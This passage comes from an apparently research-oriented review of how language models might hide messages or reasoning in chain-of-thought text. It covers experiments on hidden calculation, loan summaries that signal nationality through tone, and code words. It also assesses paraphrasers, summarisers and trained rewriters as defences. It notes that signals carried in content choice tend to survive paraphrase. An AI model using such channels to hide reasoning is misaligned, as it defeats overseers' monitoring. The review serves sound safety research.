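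The retraining test has the same limitation, although it is easier to overlook. Because the test compares scores on mathematics, it can detect only hidden content that helps with mathematics. If a model used its reasoning to keep track of a plan unrelated to the problem, losing that content would not lower its score. The steganographic gap lets the developer choose a task closer to the actual concern, such as predicting whether the model will insert a security flaw, but the developer has to think of the right task and know the correct answers.

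The receiver may also hide information by deliberately underperforming, which would make the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because a receiver that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious. It would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing which sentinel the tester was using. The method would also miss information that affects the receiver's behaviour only after the test.

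Both methods might work less well in a real investigation than in experiments where researchers know the code. In the loan tests, the researchers had trained the receiver to read each code, so they knew it was trying to use the code. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether a code exists, and can only hope that any code the model has learned to read will affect its performance.

### How likely hidden reasoning is in the first place

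How likely hidden reasoning is after a clean result depends partly on how likely it was before the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model hides its reasoning, and expects the test to detect hidden reasoning half the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2.6%. If the test would detect hidden reasoning 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the model would use a kind of signal that the paraphraser always preserves, the test can't detect it, so the chance stays at 5%.

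Schulz and colleagues provide evidence about the starting figure. They asked models to answer an ordinary question while secretly carrying out a separate calculation in the same text, and compared this hidden reasoning with hidden messaging and openly encoded reasoning. They taught the models in three ways: examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and training on correctly worked answers.

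Given only examples, several leading models could hide a message inconspicuously. When they had to calculate secretly, they typically recorded the first few steps correctly but did no better than chance on the rest. No model solved the hidden problem more accurately than it did without written reasoning. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps internally and then wrote down the results, which would mean the hidden text only carried a message and didn't help with the calculation.

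Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned to reason in openly unreadable text almost at once, and to send hidden messages within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps of training in hidden reasoning, it recorded only 69% of the intermediate results correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it invent its own method did not help.

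Training on correctly worked answers was more successful, since the models did not have to discover the method themselves. When models learned hidden reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as for messaging. Several models never reached the required accuracy, even with about ten times the training they had needed for messaging.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning requires a model to do too much at once. At each step, the model has to read its previous result, calculate the next one, hide it and continue an unrelated answer. Messaging and openly encoded reasoning each require only some of these tasks, and the models managed both. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

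These findings make it less likely that a model would accidentally learn to hide its reasoning in normal-looking text. They are much less reassuring about visibly unreadable reasoning, which the models easily learned to produce. However, an overseer has a good chance of noticing that kind of reasoning without a paraphraser, and Anthropic says that Opus 4.6's reasoning consistently looked like ordinary, understandable language.

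Hidden codes are hard to learn, which also makes Roger's test less sensitive. If a reasoning model developed a code over long reinforcement learning, a fresh copy would have to learn it from about 10,000 examples without any explanation. Some of the models that Schulz and colleagues trained failed to learn a simple method even though every example used it consistently. A copy that never learned the code would gain nothing from the original texts, so the two copies would score the same.

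The exception was when the ordinary task was to try different ways of packing items into a knapsack. Models then learned hidden reasoning with all three teaching methods. GPT-5.5, the only one of nine models to succeed from examples alone, solved 92% of the hidden problems, compared with 46% without written reasoning. The Qwen model that had struggled with the other tasks learned to record every step correctly after about 20 steps of reinforcement learning.

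Schulz and colleagues described the method to a larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, and rewarded it only for the final answer to the hidden problem, not for each hidden step. Within 30 training steps, the model always answered correctly and had begun to record the intermediate results as well. The smaller model stayed at chance under the same conditions.

Schulz and colleagues changed one of the recorded results to check that the successful models were using the hidden text. Beyond the first three or four steps, none of the models recovered the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, which suggests that they were reading their own hidden text, although the researchers do not consider this conclusive.

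The knapsack problem was easier because it left the model many arbitrary choices about which packings to try. The model could use those choices to keep its hidden record without also having to make them fit an argument. The signal was in which content the model selected, so the retraining test would probably miss the kind of hidden reasoning that models learned most easily.

Mathematics problems contain some choices of this sort, such as which approach to try first. Schulz and colleagues expect many more in the work of AI agents, where a model has to name variables and make other decisions that hardly affect the result. Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6 did not cover this kind of work, because it used only mathematics transcripts without tools.

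## What stronger rewriting removes and what it costs

Models most easily learned to hide reasoning in their choice of content, which a paraphraser has to keep. A rewriter can remove such a signal only if it is allowed to discard or change content, and the reader may need what it discards.

### What a summary leaves out

A summariser keeps only part of a text's meaning. Call that part K, and let S be the full meaning, M the hidden message and Y the summary. If the summariser words the summary without copying from the original, then

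I(M;Y) = I(M;K) ≤ I(M;S)

A paraphrase preserves everything that the text's meaning reveals about the hidden message. A summary also removes whatever the sender hid in the points it drops, leaving only what the remaining points reveal.

The guidebook page that recommends three of ten towns, in an order the writer chose, can carry about 9.5 bits. A summary that lists the same towns alphabetically removes the 2.6 bits in the order but leaves 6.9 bits in the selection. A summary that mentions only "three historic towns" removes all 9.5 bits, but readers can no longer find out which towns the page recommended.

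Making the summary short gives little protection by itself. At about one bit per word, a 100-word summary has room for about 100 bits, and the model in Roger and Greenblatt's political experiment needed only 4.2. Who chooses the points matters more. A summariser that keeps whatever the writer emphasised lets the writer send a message through emphasis, which may be partly why the model that wrote the original could still be identified from a one-paragraph summary 58.1% of the time. A summariser that fills in a fixed form and checks each entry against the source leaves the writer almost nothing to choose.

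### A loan summary that conveys nationality

Anwar and colleagues ran another version of their loan experiment, adapted from earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, to test how much a model's summaries can convey through tone. They again set the correct decision by nationality, so English applicants always failed and Welsh applicants always succeeded. The financial details alone gave the correct decision only 70% of the time.

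The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not learn on its own to signal nationality through style. The researchers therefore began with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded good summaries that used a positive tone for Welsh applicants and a negative tone for English ones, without mentioning nationality. After another 2,000 steps on the loan task, the model made about 90% of decisions correctly.

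The trained model and the original, untrained model were both given the application with the nationality removed. Adding the summary raised the trained model's accuracy from about 77% to 88%. It raised the accuracy of the untrained model, which had never learned the scheme, by twice as much, from about 66% to 88%.

Anwar and colleagues class the tone as a public code. Any capable reader takes praise as a reason to approve a loan and doubts as a reason to refuse it, so nobody needs a key. The steganographic gap was not positive, so this signal does not count as steganography under their definition.

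A public code can still conceal discrimination. When the researchers asked the two models to name the applicant's nationality, the summary helped neither. Someone reading a single summary would see only a favourable or unfavourable description, and would have to compare many summaries with the applicants' nationalities to notice the pattern.

The code might also become private. In the original experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, as Anwar and colleagues describe it, the model first used tone and then, after much more training, switched to a code that an untrained model could not read as well. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first stage, partly because their training became unstable when they continued it.

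The suspect model wrote these summaries itself. A trusted summariser would choose its own tone, but if it reported that the original favoured the applicant, it would pass on the same signal. It could avoid this by reporting only the financial figures. Accuracy on the rigged answers would then fall to about 70%, and a developer who looked only at that score would mistake the removal of the bias for damage.

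### A paraphraser trained to make the code readable

Instead of discarding hidden content, a rewriter can put it into plain words. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to do this on their coin problem. The model that knew the code wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The paraphraser was a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and it learned by reinforcement learning with this reward:

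reward = −(receiver's gain − sentinel's gain) − loss − format error

As before, the receiver has the code and the sentinel does not. On each problem, a reader's gain is 1 if the rewritten reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The loss is 1 if the receiver solved the problem with the original reasoning but fails with the rewrite. The format error is 1 if the paraphraser's output doesn't follow the required layout.

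Suppose neither reader can solve a problem without the reasoning. If the paraphraser copies the code words, only the receiver solves it, and the reward is −1. If it scrambles the code, neither reader solves the problem. The gap disappears, but the loss is 1, so the reward is again −1. If it translates the code into "heads" and "tails", both readers solve the problem and the reward is 0, the highest of the three.

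| Paraphraser | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Trained without the gap term | 51 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Trained with the gap term | 51 points | 48 points | 0.06 |

The trained paraphraser almost closed the gap between the receiver and the sentinel. The receiver performed no worse, and the sentinel improved because it could now read the reasoning. In a published example, the paraphraser changed the starting state from "Sun" to "Heads" and the next from "Moon" to "Tails". When trained without the gap term, the paraphraser left the code words in place.

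This code was easy to break because it used only four words with fixed meanings. The reasoning also openly showed whether each flip landed on the same side as the last, so once the paraphraser had learned that "Sun" meant heads, it could have worked out the other states without decoding them.

The same reward would not help with the loan summaries, which have no positive gap to close. A paraphraser that neutralised their tone would make the receiver's decisions worse and be penalised for it, so training would encourage it to keep the biased tone.

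### What the defender has to know

To train a paraphraser this way, a developer needs a trusted sentinel, texts that contain the code, and a task with known answers on which the hidden content helps. The developer must also be able to run the receiver, which is possible when a model writes reasoning for its own use but not when the intended reader is an unknown person or an outside system.

A developer who knows roughly where a signal sits can instruct the rewriter to remove it. Signals carried by reasoning behaviour survive ordinary paraphrase better than keywords do, but Zhou and May found that a rewriter told which behaviour to flatten removed much of the signal. They tested this defence on one behaviour and one set of science questions. A developer who did not know which behaviour carried the signal would have to guess or flatten many behaviours at once, including some that help the model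 reason correctly.

Knowing how a model might convey a concealed fact is more useful than knowing which fact it might conceal. In the loan task, the reward already penalised any mention of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality's effect on the decision through its tone. Paraphrasing aggressively out of general suspicion does not solve the problem either, since even the aggressive paraphraser in the earlier loan tests left codes carried by meaning almost intact.

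### Rewriting during training

Developers can also use rewriting to keep a model from forming a code in the first place. Schulz explains that models begin with readable reasoning because they learned from human text. Reinforcement learning can make that reasoning less readable. Long reasoning is also expensive, which gives developers a reason to penalise length and so push a model towards abbreviations.

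Researchers have already seen a mild form of this drift. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes models trained alternately for accuracy and for brevity. During the brevity phase, they wrote in a "telegraphic" style, with fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". Most of their ordinary language returned when training for accuracy resumed. A person can still follow these fragments, but they suggest that rewarding very short summaries could make reasoning harder to monitor.

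A paraphraser in the training loop discourages visible drift by garbling text it cannot reword accurately. But if the text looks normal, the paraphraser disrupts a hidden message only when it happens to change the features that carry the message.

A model trained with its reasoning paraphrased may adapt to whatever the paraphraser preserves. Suppose a hidden note raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points whenever it survives. A note in the wording that survives 5% of the time gives an average benefit of 0.5 points, while a note in the choice of examples that survives 95% of the time gives 9.5 points. Reinforcement learning would strengthen the second kind of note much more, so a defence meant to keep reasoning readable could push hidden content into the meaning.

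Schulz suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying a very different one, in the hope that the second will remove a code adapted to the first. This could work if the code depends on the first paraphraser's habits, such as always keeping a certain phrase, but not if the code is in content that every faithful paraphraser keeps. Training without a paraphraser avoids teaching the model to get past one, but it also removes the pressure to write readable language.

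Another design, which Schulz credits to the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, divides the work between two models. The first writes the reasoning, a paraphraser produces several versions of it, and the second model reads one version and answers. Training updates both models but not the paraphraser. The second model never sees the original wording, so the two can share a code only if it survives paraphrasing.

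Varying the rewriting may make it harder for a model to adapt, but there is little evidence for this. In a small pilot with 48 responses, *STEGOGUARD-LM* found no sustained advantage from randomised rewriting over four rounds. The attacker chose from a fixed list of methods and could not learn new ones, so the result is weak evidence about a model that adapts over thousands of training steps. Schulz notes that researchers have tested few of the techniques for keeping reasoning readable, and that developers must weigh their benefits against a "monitorability tax" in training efficiency or performance.

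### The cost to a reasoning model

Removing the chain of thought would leave nowhere in it to hide a signal, but would also lose the benefits of reasoning. When Zhou and May told three models to give only a final answer, accuracy fell by 20–33 percentage points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 28–43 points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

Such losses are hard to measure because models often reason when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open-weight models still answered at length a third of the time when told to show no working. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, reasoning seemed to add only 2.7 points over answers given under that instruction. It added 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for the model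 and cut off after a few words.

An ordinary paraphrase reduces performance much less than stronger rewriting does. Zhou and May gave models a finished chain of thought without its final answer line, and the models recovered the answer from a paraphrase as well as from the original, to within about 1%. This is an easier test than rewriting a chain of thought while the model is still working on it. In Roger's exploratory trial, splitting the reasoning into blocks, even without any rewriting, cut accuracy on MATH by 7%.

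Summarising partway through is riskier, because the model has to continue from the summary alone. *InftyThink* (2025) describes a model that reasons in rounds and carries only a summary from one round to the next. When each summary covered only the latest round, rather than all the reasoning so far, earlier conclusions gradually disappeared and scores on three benchmarks were 2.4, 6.6 and 6.1 points lower.

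Training can make up for the lost detail. In *Accordion-Thinking*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small models to summarise each stage of their reasoning, delete the details, and continue from the summaries. At first the models were less accurate than when they could see everything they had written, but the difference disappeared on mathematics problems during reinforcement learning.

This shows that a model can reason from summaries without losing accuracy, but the method is not a defence against hidden messages. The model wrote its own summaries and was rewarded only if they contained enough for it to reach the right answer. This reward would also favour a private shorthand if that helped. Yang and colleagues report that people found the summaries coherent and faithful, which makes an obviously unreadable code unlikely but does not rule out a code hidden in normal-looking text.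 For the method to work as a defence, a trusted model would have to write the summaries, and it might fail to identify which intermediate results the stronger model needed.

Some parts of a long chain of thought appear to be unnecessary for training. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on only the beginnings and ends of reasoning texts scored an average of 75.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 73.5 for a model trained on the full texts. Cutting out the middle would also remove anything hidden there, but a developer would still need to rewrite the beginning and end, because their wording would be unchanged.

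### Mathematics, code and open-ended writing

How much a rewriter can safely remove depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues made a useful comparison, although for another purpose. They gave a model finished reasoning with every word scrambled by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. In one version, the numbers stayed readable. In the other, the researchers first wrote mathematical expressions out in words, so that these were scrambled too. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects.

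| What the model could read | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 32% | 44% |
| The original reasoning | 91% | 70% |
| Scrambled words, readable numbers | 90% | 68% |
| Everything scrambled | 28% | 42% |

For school mathematics, the numbers alone preserved almost all the benefit of the reasoning. A rewriter could therefore discard most of the prose, along with any signal in it, with little loss. But if it garbled the numbers too, the model could do slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. The model was reading complete solutions, so it could sometimes copy the last number. A model in the middle of a problem would also need to know what each number meant.

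The structure of mathematical reasoning is harder to change safely. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a strong model shorten reasoning texts in four ways and trained smaller models on the results. The gentlest method only trimmed unnecessary words. The others edited individual steps, merged several steps into new statements, or replaced the whole argument with a standard template. The smaller models' accuracy on mathematics fell steadily as the rewriting became more drastic. Small errors in one step spread to later ones, and deleting numbers and operators was especially harmful.

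On general questions, the more drastic methods did at least as well as the gentle ones. Lyu and colleagues think this is because such questions usually allow several valid explanations, so an answer depends less on any one intermediate step. Having several possible explanations also gives a writer more ways to hide a message. The general questions were multiple-choice tests of science and other subjects, so the result does not show that drastic rewriting would preserve the quality of an essay.

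Long reasoning also tolerates more cutting than short reasoning because it keeps restating its main steps. When Lyu and colleagues removed a moderate share of a long text, the rest usually still contained enough of the argument. A hidden message that the writer repeated throughout the text would also tolerate more cutting, so a summariser has to remove the repetitions as well as shorten the text.

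Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested programming, where the trade-off is different. A tool can standardise layout and variable names without changing what a program does. If ten functions can appear in any order, sorting them alphabetically removes up to 21.8 bits of hidden information with almost no downside. Developers can then run the program's tests to catch many mistakes. But the choice of algorithm or data structure may also carry a signal, and changing it can make the program slower or introduce errors that the tests miss. Summarising can protect only the reasoning behind the code, because a summary of the code itself would not run.

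Open-ended writing, such as a story or a piece of advice, gives the writer the most freedom, and much of the room for a hidden message is in the content the reader asked for. A summariser could remove a signal in a story's choice of towns by leaving the towns out, but it would also remove part of the story. In mathematics, a rewriter can discard most of the wording because the content leaves little room for a message. Even plain paraphrasing lowered quality scores by 8% on Roger and Greenblatt's varied instructions, compared with a very small loss on mathematics.
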